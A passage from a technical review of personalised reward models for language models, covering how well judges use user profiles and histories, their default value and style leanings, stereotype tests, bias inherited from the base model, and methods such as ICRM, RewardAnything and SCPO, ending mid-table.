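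Accuracy also varied by subject. The Skywork classifier scored about 73% on chat and safety, 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that proofs and code leave less room for stylistic differences, which would make reasoning hard for every model. But Qwen3-235B scored 70.6% on reasoning, about the same as on safety and better than on writing. Some models must therefore be able to detect the differences in style, so the classifier's weakness on reasoning may be due more to the classifier than to the texts. Writing was the hardest subject for several judges. Writing responses averaged 1,454 tokens, compared with 412 for safety, and Zhou and Li think the extra text may distract judges from the style the user asked for.

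### A high score without a profile

In April 2026, Ma and colleagues published results that include more recent LLM judges. The best accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini-3-Flash reached on questions about lifestyle and personal development. The models in the main test had no profile, so this figure doesn't measure steerability, even though it is close to the 75% from the survey profiles.

Gemini-3-Flash scored between 72.4% and 75.9%, depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67.3% and 73.6%, and GPT-5.1 between 65.5% and 70.9%. InternLM2-7B, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.1 in all three subjects and also beat the 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2. Ma and colleagues infer that size alone doesn't produce good personal judgement and that models need training designed for it. The scores are weak evidence for this because the models had no information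 about the users, so the differences could equally reflect the models' general standards for a good answer.

The shortfall from 100% is harder to dismiss. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 98–99% of the time in the oracle test, so at least 20 points of accuracy depend on information about the user that isn't in the question.

### Adding a user's history

In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues tested whether a user's history could supply the missing information. They compared three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the question and the responses. The second added the user's raw past questions. The third replaced those questions with a short list of points the user would probably want the answer to cover.

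They trained a separate language model, which they call a planner, to produce this list. The planner learned to write the points from a question and the user's history, using training examples that included the correct points. At test time, it inferred points for a new question, and the reward model used them to judge the responses.

The reward models were less accurate with the raw history than with no profile. The inferred points consistently recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the no-profile level. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between training and use, since ordinary reward models learn from prompts and responses, and a list of old questions is neither an instruction nor part of the current conversation.

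Karl's raw history might include a question about working over Christmas and another about renting a cabin with friends. If he now asks how to answer an invitation from his parents, the reward model has to determine whether either question is relevant, infer what it reveals about him, and then evaluate the responses. The planner does the first two steps and outputs something like "how to decline politely". The reward model then only has to check which response covers that point, which is close to what it does with any other request.

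As with survey profiles, reward models did very well when given the relevant facts and much worse when they had to find or infer them. Asking GPT-4.1-Mini to identify the relevant values first helped for a similar reason that the planner did, although the planner was a separately trained model.

The two kinds of profile aren't equally difficult, though. The survey profile nearly always states the relevant value, so the model mainly has to find it. A history of questions may not state it at all. Karl's history, for example, has no line saying that he wants to decline the invitation.

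It is more puzzling that the survey profile raised accuracy while the raw history lowered it. This may be because the two benchmarks build their pairs differently. With the survey profiles, a model given no information about the user scores about 50% or less, so a confusing profile can't lower its score much. In the benchmark from Ma and colleagues, such a model can score 70% by picking the answer that is better in general. A long, unfamiliar prompt could make the model worse at picking that answer, so the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the history was useless.

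The oracle test also suggests that the problem isn't just the amount of text. In that test, Gemini-3-Flash, a strong judge, received the user's history along with the correct points to look for, and the irrelevant material did little to hurt its performance. A weaker classifier might have been affected more.

It is less clear whether the planner used the histories. It was trained on more than 24,000 questions with their correct points, so it may have learned to predict what people usually want from an answer to a given kind of question. The rejected responses were written to avoid the correct points, so even a generic prediction would help to identify those responses. Running the planner with the question but no history would show how much of the improvement came from the history.

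### Profiles in specially trained models

If the problem is a mismatch between training and use, training reward models with user information should help. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of personalised reward model on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot responses, then tested them with and without a profile. The profile improved 12 of 15 results (five methods, each tested in three subjects) for models based on Llama-3.1-8B, but only five for those based on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

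These counts make the comparison look cleaner than it is, because for two of the methods the version labelled "without profile" still received some context about the user and lacked only an added summary of the user's preferences. The clearest test is group preference optimisation, whose "without profile" version received only the question and the responses. Adding the profile changed its accuracy by between −0.8 and +4.7 points, with an average gain of about 1.5 points across both model sizes and all three subjects.

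That is a small part of the 20 or more points available. The best result with a profile among the specially trained models was 70.5%, slightly below the best without one, 71.2%. Ma and colleagues present these models as simple baselines and didn't try to maximize accuracy. They also trained on one source of data and tested on another, which would have made the task harder.

### The same models on fixed preference data

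Ghate and colleagues selected their six models using the RewardBench leaderboard, which scores models on fixed preference data. But when given a long profile, the Skywork classifier got fewer than 60% of choices right. The top model's much lower score on precise constraints in RewardBench 2 may reflect the same weakness.

The benchmark from Ma and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. Without a profile, its pairs work as fixed preference data. Two of the classifiers they tested also appear in the results from Zhou and Li, where the correct response changes with the request:

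| Classifier | Ma and colleagues: one correct answer, no profile | Zhou and Li: correct answer depends on the request |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.0% |

The first column averages the three subjects, and the second gives pairwise accuracy. InternLM2-7B scores 2.4 points higher than the Skywork model on the fixed pairs but 6.1 points lower when the correct answer depends on the request. The 2.4-point lead could be due to chance, because the margin of error for each subject is about 3 points. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 6.1-point gap, which comes from more than 39,000 comparisons. In best-of-N selection, the gap grows to 8.4 points, with InternLM2-7B at 38.2% and the Skywork model at 46.6%.

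A developer who chose between these two classifiers by accuracy on the fixed pairs would pick the one that adapts less well to what users ask for. Two models are too few to establish how often this happens, and the benchmarks also differ in subject and in how their responses were constructed. A better study would test the same large set of models on both kinds of pair, with the same topics, and check whether the two rankings agree.

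## What reward models favour by default, and how this resists steering

A reward model has to rank two responses even when it knows nothing about the user, and over many pairs its choices may lean consistently one way. A tester measures this default leaning by showing the model balanced pairs without a user profile and counting its choices. Some pairs differ only in stance and others only in style. If a model picks the secular response in 80 of 100 pairs that differ only in stance, it leans secular, whereas a model with no leaning would pick it about 50 times. These counts don't measure accuracy, because there is no correct answer without a user.

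A leaning matters for steering because the profile has to overcome it. The difference between the scores of responses A and B can be written as

d(s) = b + e(s)

where b is the difference without a profile and e(s) is the change that the profile causes. Suppose b is 1.0, which favours Ruth's response A, and each profile moves the difference by 0.6 in the right direction. The result is 1.6 for Ruth and 0.4 for Karl. The model has responded to Karl's profile, but it still ranks A first. Karl gets response B only if his profile moves the difference by more than 1.0.

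### Secular answers and a mixed leaning on self-expression

Ghate and colleagues measured the default leanings of their six models on the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. All six favoured responses in which God is unimportant, national pride is low, authority deserves no extra respect, and quality of life comes before economic and physical security. The models also tended to favour responses that implied low satisfaction with life and little political participation, but agreed less strongly on these. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people.

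The models tended towards the quadrant that combines secular and self-expression values when they were placed on the map by the same method as the survey respondents. The opposite quadrant has the most respondents.

Ghate and colleagues call the secular leaning strong and the self-expression leaning moderate. The moderate leaning may combine answers that conflict. The models prefer quality of life over security, which places them toward the self-expression end of the map, but their answers also favour low life satisfaction and political inactivity, which belong to the survival end.

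Each question has only one conversation, so the result can depend heavily on the wording of a single pair of responses. In the pair about belief in God, the secular response is the more balanced one. In a published pair about abortion, the traditional response is arguably more balanced, because it ends by asking for respect for different perspectives, while the other response mostly argues for choice. The models agreed about God and disagreed about abortion. One would expect this if they rewarded both secular views and balance, since these favour the same response about God but different responses about abortion. Two examples can't establish this, but annotators could rate all the responses for balance to test whether balance predicts the models' choices.

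With profiles, accuracy was only 1–2 points higher for users in the secular quadrants, so the leaning seems to have reduced accuracy for traditional users only slightly on average. This comparison may understate the effect, because the quadrants are coarse and some users in a secular quadrant still consider God important. Comparing religious and non-religious users on the question about God alone would test this more directly.

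### Long, formal and hard to read

When two responses differed only in style, most of the models preferred the longer, more formal and harder to read one. Gemini-2.5-Flash was the exception on length, with a clear preference for shorter responses. Ghate and colleagues suggest that its training favoured dense phrasing for applications that need quick answers, but they didn't test this.

Their account of confident language is inconsistent. The results section reports a preference for it only in GPT-4.1-Mini, but the conclusion says that five of the six models lean towards "verbose and assertive/confident completions". Five is also the number of models that preferred long responses, so the conclusion may have applied that count to confidence as well. The caption of the chart of these preferences mentions significant leanings only for length and reading difficulty. It is therefore safer to attribute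 the preference for confident language to GPT-4.1-Mini alone.

It is also hard to tell exactly which qualities the models rewarded or penalised. The instructions for the long versions asked for more examples, supporting details and background, so a model that preferred them may have been rewarding content as well as length. One warm response to the question about God recommends whatever "makes your heart sing and your spirit soar". A model could score that below a plainer response without penalising ordinary friendliness. On a standard sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the warm versions averaged 0.97 and the cold ones 0.70, so even the cold versions were fairly positive.

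### When values and style point to different responses

Ghate and colleagues also tested conflicts like Karl's choice between a long response that fits his values and a short one that doesn't. They gave the models a user's full profile without saying whether values or style mattered more. On average, the models followed style about 66% of the time and values about 34%, a gap of 32.83 percentage points. The gap was significant for all six models and largest for the classifier Skywork-Qwen-3-8B, at 46.6 points, or about 73% to 27%.

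A default preference for long responses can't explain this result. The users' style preferences are evenly split, so a model that always chose the longer response would follow them exactly half the time.

The models' default leanings on values could explain part of the gap, because they went against more of the simulated users than they matched. Without a profile, Skywork-Qwen-3-8B had an accuracy of about 45%, which implies about 43% on the pairs that values decide. If it chose the same way when given a profile, the response that fitted the user's style would win about 57% of the conflicts, a gap of 14 points. The remaining 30-plus points do seem to come from the profile. For the best-performing model, whose accuracy without a profile was 42%, the same calculation gives a gap of up to 24 points. The average of 32.83 therefore probably overstates how much the models preferred to follow style.

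Another possible explanation is that the profile has about 200 statements about values and only four about style. Ghate and colleagues tested this by giving the models four of each, including at least one value statement relevant to the conversation. The models still followed style significantly more often, so the result doesn't depend on the relevant value being hard to find in a long list.

However, the control doesn't remove the extra inference that value statements require. The differences in style were also very large, with the long versions having more than four times as many words as the short ones, while responses with opposite stances may differ only in emphasis. Testers could vary the difference in length to see how small it has to be before values affect the reward model's choice more than length does.

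### Whether following style is a fault

Ghate and colleagues call this result a "style-over-substance" bias. Researchers usually use that phrase for judges that reward polished writing over correct content. Here the user asked for the style, so following it is a form of steering.

The user had not said that values should come first, so counting the response that fits the user's values as correct is a convention, and there is a reasonable case against it. Users who state a style preference are describing directly what they want from an answer, while users who state their values may not be. Karl may be happy to read a short argument for putting family first, but may never finish a long answer that agrees with him. But if he wants advice on whether to move abroad, a recommendation that conflicts with his values is a more serious failure than a few extra paragraphs. Whether values or style should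 come first probably depends on the question.

The convention also affects the accuracy scores. One pair in six contains this conflict, so in the condition with no stated priority, counting the style response as correct would raise average accuracy by about 5.5 points (32.83/6) and Skywork-Qwen-3-8B's accuracy by nearly 8 points.

A model is much harder to defend when it doesn't follow a priority the user has stated. With the full profile, Skywork-Qwen-3-8B's accuracy stayed at about 62–63% whether the prompt put values first, put style first or gave no priority. Following the instruction to put values first could have added up to 12 points, by correcting the model's choices where values and style conflict. For this classifier at least, the preference for style seems to reflect a limit on what the prompt can change more than a judgement about what the user would want.

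### Which groups' opinions the scores resemble

Elle compared the defaults of seven older classifiers with people's actual opinions, using the same alignment score as the demographic-label test but with no label in the prompt. Overall alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for Pythia-7B.

The models were more consistent in which groups they matched best. On OpinionQA, their rankings of the 60 demographic groups had an average correlation of 0.67 between models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education particularly well, and matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes less well. Rankings were less similar on PRISM, where the correlation was below 0.5 for most traits.

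On OpinionQA, the average correlation between models was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.30 for ethnic groups. For citizenship it was only 0.05, even though five of the seven models matched the same group better. With just two groups, citizens and non-citizens, the correlation between any two models is either 1 (complete agreement) or −1 (complete disagreement). A five-to-two split makes 11 of the 21 pairs of models agree and 10 disagree, which gives an average of 0.05.

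Elle treats the shared ranking as evidence that reward models favour some groups' opinions over others, but the ranking might instead reflect how divided each group is. A reward model with no opinion would give each of three ordered answers a third of the probability. If one group splits 40%, 35% and 25% between the answers, and another splits 80%, 15% and 5%, the model's alignment is about 0.93 with the first group and 0.63 with the second, although it favours neither group's view. Any model with fairly even scores would produce the same ranking. This explanation would fit the poor match with people at the political extremes, who probably answer political questions more uniformly. Ranking the groups by their alignment with an even distribution would show how much of the pattern it explains.

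This could also help reconcile Elle's results with the secular leaning that Ghate and colleagues found, which seems to fit poorly with the opinions of the American South. The studies also used different models and questions. Elle's models are old, so the group rankings may not hold for current ones.

### Stereotypes that cancel out in the average

Elle also tested for stereotypes using BBQ, a dataset of questions about pairs of people from different groups. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to choose who probably planted the bomb. One version gives no further evidence, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the other, the Christian confesses.

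The models behaved very differently. On BBQ, the two Pythia models tended to choose "unknown", while Beaver never did. With the "unknown" answers removed, Beaver chose the stereotyped answer on 60% of the questions where it was wrong and on 50% of those where it was right. On StereoSet, UltraRM, one of the better models on BBQ, favoured stereotyped sentences. Beaver and two other models chose stereotypes, their opposites and irrelevant sentences about equally often, which suggests that they understood the task poorly.

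In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and studied five strong ones in detail. On StereoSet, leading models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but to prefer those about gender and profession. An overall score can hide this completely. The dataset has 1,054 pairs about race or religion and 1,069 about gender or profession. If a model avoids the stereotype in 58% of the first set and 42% of the second, it avoids stereotypes in almost exactly 50% of all pairs and looks neutral.

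Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench, which uses fixed preference data, tended to stereotype less only in some categories. Across 24 models, the correlation between RewardBench score and avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender. The negative correlation could be due to chance with so few models, but there is no sign that higher-scoring models show less gender stereotyping.

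The study also shows how much a default leaning can depend on the prompt. In one task, the five models had to choose the more pleasant of two situations. They scored between 42% and 59% when the prompt was a general question that didn't mention pleasantness, and between 69% and 79% when it asked for a pleasant situation. On a task about everyday morality, a classifier with 70 billion parameters went from 39% to 99.6% when the prompt included an instruction. Its low score without one had looked like a preference for immoral actions. Testers should therefore check that a leaning appears under several neutral prompts before calling it a default. The classifier's improvement is also encouraging for steering, since it shows that a classifier can follow a criterion stated in a few words.

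### What the base model contributes

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, so some of its leanings could predate the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence for this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

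They then compared the ranks of agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the difference was not simply a preference for certain words regardless of the question.

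The difference was medium-sized, and the Llama models also had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five and none for the Gemma models.

Results for other values were less clear. The Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than the Llama models did, whether the question was about the best or the worst thing ever. They may just reward those words more in general.

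*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier paper by five of the same researchers, found that the base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much reward models' token rankings differed. In one comparison, a single developer had used the same preference data to train reward models based on Gemma and Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

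Christian and colleagues traced the difference back through the earlier stages of training. They found the same pattern in the probabilities that two small Gemma and Llama models assigned to the two kinds of words, both after instruction tuning and before it, when the models had only been pretrained.

They also compared the two families by treating the log ratio of their probabilities as an implicit reward, as in DPO. A raw log ratio can be huge for a token that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the token's average probability:

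score = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

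These comparisons alone can't show that the base model causes the difference, because most developers also use their own data and settings. Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on both bases, keeping the data and settings the same across the two, and repeated the comparison with different sources and amounts of preference data. The difference appeared again and was, in their words, "surprisingly durable".

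### What remains conjecture

The training experiments show that the choice of base model affects a reward model's values. They don't identify what in the base model is responsible, since Gemma and Llama differ in pretraining data, architecture and much else. The results also come from ranking single words, not comparing two answers about family, so they don't test whether a Gemma-based reward model would favour Ruth's response more than a Llama-based one would.

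Differences between base models can explain why reward models disagree, but not why they share a secular leaning. The six models that Ghate and colleagues tested come from several families and all lean secular, so the cause must be something they have in common. Ghate and colleagues suggest that it is the pretraining data and annotators, citing earlier findings that language models resemble the populations of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They similarly attribute the preference for formal language to the professional tone of instruction-tuning data. Both explanations are plausible, but they didn't test them by varying the data or the annotators.

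The benchmark could be another shared cause. GPT-4o wrote every response, and if it wrote the secular ones a little better, all six models might favour them for that reason. Testing the models on response pairs written by people from both traditional and secular backgrounds would help rule this out. Researchers could test the role of annotators by training reward models from the same base model on preferences collected in different countries, then comparing the models' choices when given no profile.

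## Training and prompting methods that make reward models steerable

Adding a user profile at test time does little for classifiers that never learned to use one, so some researchers include information about preferences in training. Others leave the model unchanged and break the judgement into easier steps. The methods differ most in what they condition on, which can be example choices, written principles, a learned representation of the user, numerical targets or a country.

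### Example choices

Hong and colleagues train a classifier to score responses using example comparisons. Its input starts with N examples, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, followed by a new prompt and the response to score. The input includes no instructions explaining what the examples are for. N ranges from 1 to 16 during training.

The method, variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM), outputs two numbers for each response, a utility u and a confidence s. For responses A and B, these give

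μ = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

τ = ln(1 + e^s(A)) + ln(1 + e^s(B)) + 1

The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula. Here μ is the estimated probability that someone with the preferences in the examples would choose A, and a higher τ means less uncertainty about that estimate. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. If μ is 0.73 and τ is 3, the standard deviation is 0.22, so the true probability could easily be 50%. If τ is 30 instead, the standard deviation is only 0.08.

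When the annotator chose A, the training penalty is

L = −(average of ln z) + λ · KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1))

where z is the unknown probability of choosing A, averaged over the model's Beta distribution. The first term pushes μ towards 1. The second pulls the belief back towards Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, which treats every probability as equally likely. Hong and colleagues prove that for a single comparison, the penalty is lowest at

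μ = (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ) and τ = 2 + 1/λ

With λ = 1, μ is 2/3 and τ is 3. With λ = 0.1, μ is 11/12 and τ is 12. One would reach the same beliefs by starting with no opinion and then watching someone choose A once in the first case and ten times in the second, or 1/λ times in general.

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has no such stopping point, because if annotators always choose A, the penalty keeps falling as the two scores move further apart. Under the theorem, with λ = 0.1, the best difference in utility is ln 11, or about 2.4. In the main version of ICRM, the weight is λ divided by the number of examples, N, so the limit loosens as examples accumulate. With λ = 0.1 and eight examples, the best μ is 81/82, or about 99%. The theorem treats every comparison separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so the theorem describes the target of training and doesn't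 guarantee what the model will output.

The most prominent result is on RM-Bench, which has fixed preference data on chat, safety, code and mathematics. ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. Most of this gain only brought ICRM level with an ordinary classifier trained on the same preference data as ICRM, which scored 70.2% with no examples. The remaining 0.6 points are within ICRM's variation between runs. Still, the examples helped ICRM, whereas adding 64 of them lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 67.8% and a second ordinary classifier's from 68.2% to 64.9%.

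The test with reversed labels is much better evidence of steering. When the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest response, ICRM did too on up to 89% of new pairs.

In the calibration test, the examples came from a safety dataset and the new pairs were human-written moral dilemmas, so the model had to apply a preference from one subject to another. As Hong and colleagues reversed more of the examples, ICRM chose the reversed preference more often. Its calibration error was lower than that of a Qwen3-4B judge with 8, 16, 32 or 64 examples.

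A further experiment suggests that the pull towards the uniform distribution is important for calibration. It used 32 examples and new pairs from the safety data:

| Training method | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with examples | 0.26 |
| ICRM without the uniform pull | 0.25 |
| ICRM with a fixed weight | 0.14 |
| ICRM with the weight divided by N | 0.10 |

Guessing gives an error of about 0.27, so the first two methods did hardly better than guessing, even though they also trained on examples. With only four examples, the fixed weight worked best, with an error of 0.20 compared with 0.24 for the divided weight.

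Hong and colleagues also varied the mix of examples between harmless requests that a model should answer and harmful requests that it should refuse. ICRM favoured answering when more of the examples were harmless, and refusing when more were harmful. They summarise the trade-off between accuracy on the two kinds of request as the area under a curve, which reached 0.99 out of 1 with 32 examples. This is weaker evidence of steering than it looks, because a good fixed reward model could favour both answering the harmless requests and refusing the harmful ones. Bradley-Terry training with examples already reached 0.93.

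Finally, they used ICRM to train a small language model in mathematics, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as the examples. The trained model solved 53.8% of the problems in MATH500, compared with 51.4% when trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% when trained with a program that checked its answers. The lead over the ordinary reward model is about 12 problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. The reward was a rule of thumb: each response's utility multiplied by a function of its confidence. The training penalty depends only on differences in utility, so adding 5 to every utility would not change the penalty but could change which response gets the higher reward.

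### Written principles

A user with few recorded choices can still write a sentence about what they want. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model trained to take a principle in plain language, a prompt and several responses. The model writes out its reasoning, scores each response and ranks them.

RewardAnything presents 200 principles about logic, content, structure, style and tone, such as favouring clear, concise language without jargon, and samples 50 of them for a benchmark called RABench. Its reward model is trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes several evaluations of the same responses, and training makes the evaluations with higher rewards more likely. Format accounts for 15% of the reward and agreement with a reference ranking for 85%.

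The agreement part penalises large mistakes more than small ones. If the reference scores are 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, swapping A and B is penalised more than swapping B and C. This suits a steerable model because, when Karl asks for short answers, confusing a 50-word response with a 200-word one is a worse mistake than confusing it with a 60-word one.

RABench takes its prompts from RewardBench but discards the original responses and labels. For each combination of prompt and principle, ten LLMs wrote responses that tried to follow the principle. Four other LLMs scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm kept the longest ranking in which at least three of these judges supported every pairwise preference. Two people then checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted. The two checkers agreed 89% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects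 for chance agreement, was 0.57. The benchmark has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. That is about 32 pairs per ranking, so the typical ranking kept eight or nine of the ten responses.

Yu and colleagues report that existing reward models generalised poorly on RABench, and that their own model adapted to new principles without retraining. They also report that simply giving their model a well-defined principle produced state-of-the-art results on an established benchmark of fixed preferences.

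The benchmark makes it hard to tell how much of this is steering. All ten LLMs were trying to follow the same principle, so a stronger LLM would often write the better response whatever the principle was. A reward model that ignored the principle but recognised good writing would therefore do better than chance. Mirroring would fix this by reusing the responses written for "encourage detailed responses" under "favour brief responses", where the ranking should largely reverse.

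*RLBFF* (2025), from NVIDIA, extracts more than 1,000 principles from feedback that people wrote about responses. It turns each principle into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response is free of jargon, and trains a reward model to answer these questions. The criteria come from what people praised or criticised, and they cover a much wider range than Yu and colleagues' 200.

The resulting reward models scored 81.4% on JudgeBench, the highest on its leaderboard on September 24, 2025. But JudgeBench uses pairs with an objectively correct response, so this score is weak evidence of steerability. *RLBFF* also introduces PrincipleBench, which is more relevant because it measures whether a reward model follows a specific principle. The paper reports top performance on that benchmark too.

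R3, another group of judges, and its multilingual version, mR3, accept different rubrics as input. Ma and colleagues tested both without a user's profile or rubric. R3 averaged 66–70% across the three subjects, depending on model size, and mR3 averaged 64–66%. These scores are similar to those of ordinary reward models, but the test omitted the rubrics that R3 was designed to use.

A written principle works better for Karl's preference for short answers than for his outlook on life. He could write "treat family as one source of support among several", but that wouldn't help when he asks about immigration. He would need many principles to cover most of his questions, and the reward model would again have to find the relevant one.

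### Learned representations of users

Some methods summarise the user with numbers or text that the system works out itself:

- Variational preference learning (VPL) uses an encoder to compress what it knows about a user's preferences into a hidden vector. The reward model then takes this vector as an extra input.
- PAL learns a few prototypes, each with its own way of scoring responses, and describes a user as a mixture of them.
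- Group preference optimisation (GPO) adds a small network on top of a language model. The network sees a few of a group's preferences and predicts the rest.
- SynthesizeMe writes a persona from a user's past interactions and puts it in the reward model's prompt.

PAL represents each user as a mixture of prototypes. Suppose one prototype scores A 2.0 points above B on the family question, and another scores B 1.5 points above A. If Karl is 20% the first and 80% the second, A's score minus B's is 0.2 × 2.0 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.8, so B scores higher. PAL needs to learn only Karl's two percentages, because other users' data has already shaped the prototypes.

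Ma and colleagues trained five personalised reward models: these four and a plain Bradley-Terry model. The table shows their results on Personalized RewardBench, averaged over the three subjects.

| Method | 3B model, no profile | 3B model, profile | 8B model, no profile | 8B model, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
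| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

Bradley-Terry, the simplest method, has the highest average, which it reaches on the smaller model without the added persona. VPL has the best average with a profile on the 8-billion-parameter model, but does only slightly better than chance on the smaller one. Adding the profile raises PAL's score by more than 5 points on one model and lowers it by almost 6 on the other. If these scores measured the quality of the underlying ideas, the ranking would probably be more stable across two models from the same family.

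The scores are also weak evidence of how well the original methods work. The benchmark has one question per user and no record of which responses that user preferred before, so Ma and colleagues had to change the methods. PAL originally learns a separate set of mixture weights for each user in training. They replaced this with a network that predicts the weights from the user's five most recent posts. For VPL, they turned the user's information into a text description and used a frozen language model to encode it together with the prompt. For SynthesizeMe, they turned the persona into an embedding (a list of numbers) and gave it to the same kind of model as the Bradley-Terry baseline.

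Karl's posts are also weaker evidence of his mixture than his choices would be. A fairer test would give each method perhaps 10 or 20 of a user's past choices and have it predict new ones.

### Numerical targets

Few-shot comparative regression uses a formula to pick the response closest to a user's numerical targets, without training the language model. To test the method, Adams and colleagues needed responses with known amounts of each attribute, so they rebuilt two human-labelled datasets.

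The first is the Moral Integrity Corpus, in which chatbots answer moral questions from Reddit. For each response, three annotators each wrote a relevant rule of thumb, such as "you should keep your promises", marked which moral foundations the rule involved and said whether the response agreed with the rule. For each annotator, Adams and colleagues scored each foundation +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 otherwise. They then added the three annotators' scores for each foundation and rescaled the total to between 0 and 1. If two annotators see a response as supporting loyalty and the third doesn't mention loyalty, the total is 2 and the loyalty label is (2 + 3)/6 ≈ 0.83.

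On this scale, 0.5 can mean that loyalty is irrelevant or that annotators disagreed about it. With a target of 0.3, Karl would therefore be requesting a response that goes somewhat against loyalty. To express indifference instead, he would have to leave loyalty out of his targets, which the method allows.

The second dataset, HelpSteer2, has ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which needed only rescaling. The final tests contained 336 moral questions and 500 HelpSteer2 prompts.

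To score an attribute, the LLM sees all the candidate responses together, along with five similar examples that people have already scored. It gives a reason before each score. Adams and colleagues sampled these scores five times and averaged them. They compared this with stating the targets in the prompt and letting the LLM choose:

| Dataset and model | Targets in the prompt | Comparative regression |
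|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions, Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Using the larger model improved results a lot on HelpSteer2 but barely at all on the moral questions. This may be partly because the moral labels depend on which rule each of three annotators happened to think of.

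This test nearly uses mirrored pairs, because the responses stay the same while the targets change. Adams and colleagues also compared two extremes, with every target at 1 or every target at 0. Ordinary reward models did much better with the high targets than the low ones, especially on HelpSteer2. LLMs given the targets in the prompt also did poorly with the low ones. Comparative regression had similar accuracy on both, presumably because the formula makes the final choice and has no built-in bias toward either.

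Opposite targets don't always reverse which of two responses is correct. Suppose one response scores 1 and 0 on two attributes, and another scores 0.5 on both. The second is closer to both a target of (1, 1) and a target of (0, 0), because it is at the midpoint between them. Some targets are also unrealistic. Hardly anyone wants a response that is low in correctness, so targets for complexity and verbosity would better reflect how users differ.

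The method takes longer than a single judgement because each attribute needs its own prompt, but a developer can store the scores and reuse them for any user. If Karl changes his target for liberty from 0.9 to 0.6, the developer only has to rerun the last step of the calculation.

### Separate models for countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each of seven countries, so the specification determines which model scores a response and adds nothing to the prompt. The data consists of choices by PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

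The method, SCPO, starts from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. It first filters out choices that the global model already predicts, then gives less weight to those that it strongly disagrees with. For a pair in which the participant chose y⁺ over y⁻, it keeps the pair if the global model's probability for y⁺ is below a threshold, and sets the weight to

W = the smaller of 1 and e^((r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))/β)

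where r is the global model's score. Suppose the global model scores response A 2.0 and response B 1.0, and a Chilean participant chose B. The global model gives B a probability of 27%, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps the pair. With β = 1, its weight is e^−1 ≈ 0.37. If A had scored 4.0, the weight would be only 0.05.

Oh and colleagues reason that small disagreements often reflect real cultural differences, while large ones are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views. That may often be true, but SCPO's weighting can't distinguish mistakes from deep cultural differences. If a country's people differ from the global model most on religion, SCPO will learn least from them on that subject.

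More seriously, the filter can reverse a group's apparent preference. Suppose 73 of 100 Chileans prefer A, and the global model also scores A higher. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 73 choices for A and keeps the 27 for B, so Chileans appear to prefer B unanimously. This probably explains why filtering alone did so badly.

The table shows average accuracy over the seven countries. The OpenAssistant model is a small classifier, and Tülu 3 has 8 billion parameters. The middle column covers only the choices that the OpenAssistant global model gets wrong.

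| Version | OpenAssistant, all choices | OpenAssistant, choices that the global model gets wrong | Tülu 3, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 58.6% | 0% | 62.6% |
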